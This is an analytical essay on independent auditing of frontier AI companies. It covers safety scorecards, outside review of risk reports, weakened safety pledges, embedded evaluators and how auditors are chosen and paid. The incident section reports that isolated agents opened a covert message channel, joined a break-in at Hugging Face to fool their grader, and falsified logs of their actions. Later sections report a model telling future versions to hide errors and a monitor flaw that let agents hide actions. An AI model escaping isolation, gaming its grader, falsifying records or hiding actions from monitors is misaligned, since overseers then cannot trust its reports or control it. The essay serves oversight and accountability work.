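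The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July, relies on expert judgement instead. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven volunteers, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that humans might lose control of.

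Unlike yes-or-no indicators, expert graders can tell a thoughtful framework from an empty one. But their standards are harder to reproduce, and the institute says openly that it wants to put reputational pressure on companies. Several graders also run or founded organisations that campaign on AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

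The choice of rubric makes a large difference. Meta met two-thirds of the White House indicators but got a D+ in the index. Meta may have changed in the 18 months between the two assessments, but they also measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for documentary evidence that a company had done what it promised, while the index's graders judged whether its conduct was good enough.

Some evidence suggests that scorecards have an effect. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen of an older index that rates telecoms and technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy material. For AI, the main benefit of a scorecard is that it can include companies that would never let an evaluator in. Readers can also see at once which companies publish least, although a scorecard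 can't establish what happens inside any of them.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

A reviewer who reads a company's confidential safety analysis can question the reasoning behind a decision. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are the best-known example. They assess whether a model that had developed its own aims could secretly do serious damage, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. In 2025, METR reviewed the first report, a pilot on Claude Opus 4. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument.

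More reports followed, partly because the tests had become less useful. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of research ability at which its policy required a formal case about sabotage. But it said that this level was getting harder to rule out, and that doing so involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage report anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

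The policy that took effect that month replaced these with broader risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and set rules for outside review. Under Anthropic's current rules, a reviewer receives the report with almost nothing blacked out and has 30 days to comment in public. The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether Anthropic was right to withhold material from the public version. Reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the choice of reviewer and can also demand a review.

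These are good terms, but Anthropic has to apply them only in narrow circumstances. A review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out something important. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition. For less capable models, it says only that it will work toward regular outside review, which it describes as an experiment.

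Another weakness is that the outside review may come late. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report before it goes to the board, and the outside reviewer may not receive it until a week after the board does. By the time the review appears, customers may have been using the model for a month. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and that it may require this later.

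Reviewers also have to work largely with the evidence that Anthropic chose to include. The rules provide for follow-up questions but don't give reviewers a right to run their own tests or pick records at random. A careful reviewer can spot a gap in an argument but is much less likely to notice that the company left out an experiment with unfavorable results.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own tests. A company can skip outside tests only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. If it couldn't find one, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is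 acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible but open to abuse. The company itself first judges that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, which is one of the things an outside test should establish. Because evaluators are scarce, a company could search half-heartedly and still plausibly claim that nobody suitable was available.

### Investigating after an incident

After an incident, investigators can examine what a company's systems did instead of relying on predictions. The first large example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI had been testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent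 six days at OpenAI's offices trying to find out why.

They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had discovered a way to leave each other messages in a software storage system. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the intended route. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but still took part.

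Many of them also wanted to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected the marking program to check how they had reached the answer, which it did not do in OpenAI's set-up. Some made a record show one command while a different one ran, and METR found signs of this in about 7% of the records it examined. All the cases it saw were small trials. Even so, this is a warning for auditors, who tend to treat a company's logs as solid evidence.

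METR's access was unusually good in some respects. It received about 1,300 records that OpenAI said were unredacted, including the agents' written reasoning, although most had small gaps. It also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI originally offered two days of access, but when METR pointed out gaps in its early drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much more data. The final report is therefore based on far better evidence than the first version.

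OpenAI kept control in other respects. It set the dates that METR could examine and agreed with METR on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the test's design had contributed. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's plans to put things right, or how the behaviour arose in training. An outsider would need to examine those matters to decide whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments. The Next Web reported that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

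According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry must include running the models involved and searching their training data. METR could do neither in this case. OpenAI had shut down the main model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this concern affected its editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

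METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because three people could not read such long records in six days. The team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, called the work a "slop-vestigation". The article also noted that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company".

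The basic account of events is probably sound. METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The anecdotes and the descriptions of what agents were thinking are less reliable, because METR could not check many of them by hand. Future investigators could reduce this problem by using a different company's model for the analysis, although they would still need OpenAI's permission to run the records through it.

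### When a company rewrites its promises

All three kinds of check are vulnerable to the company changing its promise. Critics of voluntary commitments argue that this makes outside scrutiny nearly pointless, since a company about to fail can lower the standard and pass. Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the most important test of this argument, because the company had made one of the clearest promises in the industry.

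The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this originally meant Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, regardless of what anyone else did.

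Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with conditional promises. Under its current policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing but has not promised to.

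Anthropic's main reason for the new policy is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that the new policy's risk reports and published safety goals would make it more accountable in other ways.

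The argument is coherent, but much of it depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing that claim, and no auditor could verify it. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and the new version removes the obligation in most of those cases.

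The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Anthropic's change "moving goalposts". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. If each company can cite its competitors as a reason to relax its commitments, standards can fall across the whole group without any company breaking a rule.

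The revision also made the promise much harder to check. Under the old policy, an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic had trained a model past a threshold without the required protections. Under the new one, the auditor would first have to establish what Anthropic knew about its competitors' unreleased models and whether that amounted to clear evidence. Even with full access to Anthropic, the auditor might be unable to tell whether the company had broken the promise.

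Companies can also stop for reasons other than a pledge. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But it did so after a public disaster and chose the terms itself.

Smaller revisions can matter too. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of disloyal employees that one of its security standards had to defend against, in the same month that it first applied stronger safeguards to a model. The July 2026 revision changed the definition of automated research so that Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress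 is steady or slowing, even if it estimates that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The change also affects when Anthropic has to let in an outside reviewer, because compulsory review depends on the same threshold. Each of these changes has a defensible rationale, but an auditor who checked only the latest text would miss all of them.

Not every revision loosened the rules. The April 2026 version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside review. Anthropic also publishes a changelog and keeps old versions online, so outsiders can trace the changes. The critics are right that a company can escape a promise by rewriting it, but a company that keeps such a record can't easily do so unnoticed.

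Auditors can make it harder for a company to escape a safety commitment by weakening it. They could judge each model against the policy in force when its training began, and list every later change that would have altered the verdict. A company could also agree to give notice before weakening a rule, so that the weaker rule never applied to a model already in development. Laws that make frameworks binding can punish a company for ignoring its own rules, but they don't solve this problem if the company can still rewrite those rules. Even Anthropic's own policy says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide, for all the relevant developers, whose safety arguments are adequate.

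## Evaluators placed inside companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a sustained period, with access to its staff, systems and documents. A conventional pre-release test examines one version of a model, usually a late one. An embedded evaluator can follow a model during training, ask engineers about decisions as they make them, and warn of problems before managers have settled on a release date. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators.

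### What presence adds

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research argues for placing evaluators inside companies. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development, so such tests could not have caught them. Tests of the final version also come too late to prevent harm during internal use, and they miss gaps in the company's own monitoring. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but its point about timing holds regardless.

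Some of what evaluators most need to know is visible only during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that, as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour whatever the grading program rewards over what users ask for. Someone testing the finished model might notice this behaviour, but an evaluator who can query checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training, can also find out when it started and ask the staff what they changed that week.

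A small pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 provides the best evidence that embedded evaluators find real faults. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

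The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier work, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes. The pilot therefore probably made OpenAI safer, but it gave outsiders little basis for judging how safe it was.

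### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to embed independent evaluators in the company. Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

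The same month, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In its announcement, quoted by CNBC (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

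Accenture is an awkward choice for a first independent evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. A damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet. Faculty's staff may still do careful work, but Anthropic does not appear to have published detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Accenture may publish a critical finding over Anthropic's objection, or who besides Anthropic's managers would receive it.

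### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedding also depends on employees feeling free to talk. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang while it was still negotiating with outside assessors. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside evaluators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents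 think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied leaking any.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement on 9 October, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of the company's rules on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had mentioned in their open letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They did not specify the breach, saying the company keeps employment matters private. They also said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside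 assessors.

Outsiders can't tell from this evidence who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the leak. But the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking even if they were justified. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Unless employees know what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say very little. Legal protection for whistleblowers only partly solves this, because much of what an evaluator needs is ordinary talk about work that no one would think to report as wrongdoing.

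### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the company's four assessors. They will examine different things under different terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
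| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope; a second study of monitoring is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no fee; a public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

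The non-profit research group Transluce has given the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many records of past training and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says explicitly that this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

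Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the danger from unreleased models is one of the main reasons for having evaluators inside companies. The full findings, including those about the internal model, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

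Apollo's team works under different rules. It can see relevant code, training data and the rewards models received, and it can query checkpoints, but only for agreed questions, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything simply because it looks bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these limits in public as an essential part of the agreement.

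Under one of its rules, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can report this only if the logs show it or OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that only an insider could supply.

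Much less is public about the other two. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than an audit, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers debug their models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its autonomy, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to evaluate a company that might buy it.

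Critics mostly accept that the four groups are competent but object to the terms of the assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent inquiry wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) thezvi is more welcoming, noting that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but observes that none of the four studies checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Auditors most need to be inside the company for that task, and scorecards based on public documents do it worst.

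OpenAI has some reason to be cautious. Evaluators may work for competing developers, and companies worry that they could carry secrets from one to another. OpenAI's published protocols therefore cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The company intends to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. If that happens, the present arrangement will look like a reasonable first step. But secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose which colleagues the six people it already trusts with its training data may talk to.

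By December, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. If this account is accurate, Apollo could spend four months inside OpenAI and still not be able to say whether OpenAI's models work against their developers.

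### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents these assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

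1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
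4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

CNA (2026) reported that the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

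Under this timetable, the first committee meeting will have little to review. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to examine a company whose minimum standards might not exist until the last day of that month. Apollo's four months at OpenAI can't end before mid-March, even if they began on the day of the announcement. There may also be too few auditors, since METR, perhaps the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

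The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that the accord sets no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. It contains no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, how to test, or whether anyone must publish the results. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when it learns of a serious danger. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time.

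Another gap is that the auditor has to assess whether controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. If a company designs its monitor to check one conversation in a thousand, and it does, the auditor could truthfully report that the monitor is working as intended. Financial auditors face a similar limit, but they measure accounts against rules that the company didn't write. The minimum standards for AI due in January are internal, so companies could be writing the rules they are audited against.

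California may go further. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to admit embedded evaluators.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Governments have placed inspectors inside dangerous or fragile businesses for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and the same immediate access as a regular employee, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. Plant staff may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The law gives these inspectors roughly what Altman promised, and their agency can order the plant to shut down.

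Even so, inspectors on site can fail to understand what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The commission had inspectors at the plant while the damage developed, and its own review concluded that it had failed to put together information it already had. An embedded AI evaluator with thousands of training records to read could easily make the same mistake.

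Banking offers better statistical evidence. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a federal bank regulator closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more relative to their capital than similar banks did, which suggests that distance weakened supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors, with banks of the same size elsewhere. The closely watched banks held safer loans, and the study found no sign that they grew more slowly or earned less. Both studies show that close supervision can work, but they concern regulators with legal powers, and evaluators working inside a company at its invitation may not have the same effect.

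Working closely with a company can also make evaluators too lenient, even without corruption. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. He found a culture of excessive deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed described seeing examiners fall under a bank's influence within three weeks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared federal and state examiners who took turns inspecting the same banks on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. The study attributed the gap largely to the state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and found little support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

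The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally limited an inspector to about seven years at one plant, and fixed rotation exposed lenient bank examiners because someone else soon examined the same books. AI companies could similarly have two groups examine the same question in turn. OpenAI has instead given each of its four assessors a separate subject, so none of them will routinely check another's work.

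Short visits make evaluators less likely to grow fond of their hosts, but they leave evaluators dependent on the company to let them return. A resident inspector at a plant keeps the post even after writing a harsh report. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will end in mid-January, and it had not settled the details of its return when it announced the pilot. It may well be negotiating those details with OpenAI while writing its first report on the company.

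## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditors

An evaluator that hopes a company will invite it back has much the same conflict of interest as an accountant who hopes to keep a client. Under the auditee-pays model, which is normal in financial auditing, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's contract to a more lenient one. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

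The incentive to keep a client happy can be strong. As a rough example, suppose an evaluator makes $200,000 a year from a contract and expects five renewals if the client is satisfied, so an honest report could cost it $1 million. If a false report had a one in twenty chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, more than many evaluators own, to make lying unprofitable on average. If someone re-checked one report in five and always caught the lie, a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough. Few evaluators would lie outright for money, but the same pressure affects smaller decisions, such as whether to call a fault "serious" or "moderate".

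More competition among auditors can make them more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose and pay the garage that tests their car. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

Some AI evaluators avoid the problem of fees by refusing them. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But evaluators also need access, which only the company can give. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them, CalMatters reported. A pollution inspector turned away from a factory can still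 take samples from the river downstream, but an AI evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the company gives access. Paying evaluators from another source would therefore remove only part of the company's influence.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Starting in 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors. Gujarat limited how many plants each auditor could take on and made plants change auditors periodically, but the regulator still suspected many of the reports were worthless.

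For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one.

The new system changed several things at once. It assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was fixed and well above what plants had typically paid. Independent technical staff later repeated some of the auditor's measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

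The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, regardless of what the plants emitted. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% did according to the back-checks.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the law. Auditors who worked under both systems during the experiment reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the false reports, rather than a lack of skill or equipment.

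The plants' emissions then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations relative to the plants in the old system. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was also most likely to punish.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received all of them together. The higher fee may have mattered as well as its source, since an auditor whose fee doesn't cover proper measurements has a reason to invent them. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

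### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so a fund paying for a dozen a year would need at least $12 million. The largest developers could easily afford that between them.

Back-checks would work for some parts of an AI audit and might be easier than in Gujarat. A chimney's emissions change from hour to hour, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the first team tested and give it to a second. The developer would have to save that version of the model, its settings and the surrounding software. The second team would need the first team's methods, because small differences in set-up can change test results.

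Much of what an AI auditor reports is judgment rather than measurement, though. If one auditor finds a company's case for releasing a model convincing and another doesn't, no measurement can show which is right. Paying auditors for accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did in its second year, would therefore be risky. An auditor might concentrate on questions with checkable answers, or report whatever it expected a second team to conclude. Two teams using the same flawed test could also agree and both be wrong.

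Random assignment would carry over to AI least well. An auditor in Gujarat could annoy one plant and still have hundreds of others to work for, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers and not many more competent evaluators. Evaluators also specialise, so it would make little sense to assign Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, to inspect a company's physical security. If only two groups are qualified to answer a question, picking one at random is nearly as predictable as choosing one.

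Assignment would be useful even if it weren't random, as long as someone other than the company chose the auditor, so that a harsh report didn't put the auditor's next job at risk. Companies would reasonably ask for a veto over auditors who also work for a competitor. They should have to justify each veto to whoever makes the assignment, since an unlimited right to refuse would let them largely choose their own auditor again.

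Gujarat also had a regulator that could close plants. The heaviest polluters cleaned up because an honest reading could have serious consequences for them. An honest AI audit would probably change less if no authority could act on it.

### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

The mildest remedy is to make auditors disclose who pays them and what other business they do with the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard already asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers discount a doubtful report, but experiments suggest that readers are bad at this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated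 more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

Cooling-off periods address the risks of people moving between companies and their auditors. Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. Without such a rule, an auditor might go easy on a future employer, and a former auditor would know what the audit team tends to overlook.

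AI evaluation is a small field, so a five-year ban on auditing by former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the people who understand how those companies work. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI for seven years before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for audits, according to The Decoder. A one-year ban on auditing one's own former work seems a fair compromise, but it does little about evaluators who hope the company will hire them later.

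### Pooled money and a neutral clearinghouse

A stronger remedy is for companies to pay into a common fund that they don't control. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently managed fund, partly because competitors who pool their money can face problems under competition law. It cites the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran independently of the industry. To qualify, assessors would need a record of finding faults in models and good security of their own. The fund would also keep a list of approved methods and update it as the science improved.

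If companies pay auditors from a pooled fund, no single company can withdraw an auditor's fee after a bad report. The companies could still all stop contributing to the fund if they disliked the auditors' work, unless the law required them to contribute. A company could also refuse to give an auditor access, even if the auditor were well funded.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published on 28 September, adds assignment to the pool. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that Congress create a federal clearinghouse with four jobs:

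1. It would supervise AI auditing firms directly on the government's behalf.
2. It would accredit auditors against clear minimum standards.
3. It would collect fees from developers that opt in, to provide steady funding and help new auditors enter the market.
4. It would assign an auditor to each audit, so that neither the developer nor the auditor chose the other.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under public supervision to a federal agency that does the testing itself. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent commissions. But the clearinghouse that assigned the auditors would be a federal body too, and a president who wanted lenient audits could presumably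 put pressure on its officials.

The bigger problem is that the fee is optional. Careful companies would be the most likely to join, and a company that expected a bad result could stay out. Membership would have to bring some advantage, such as government contracts or cheaper insurance, or be compulsory for the largest developers.

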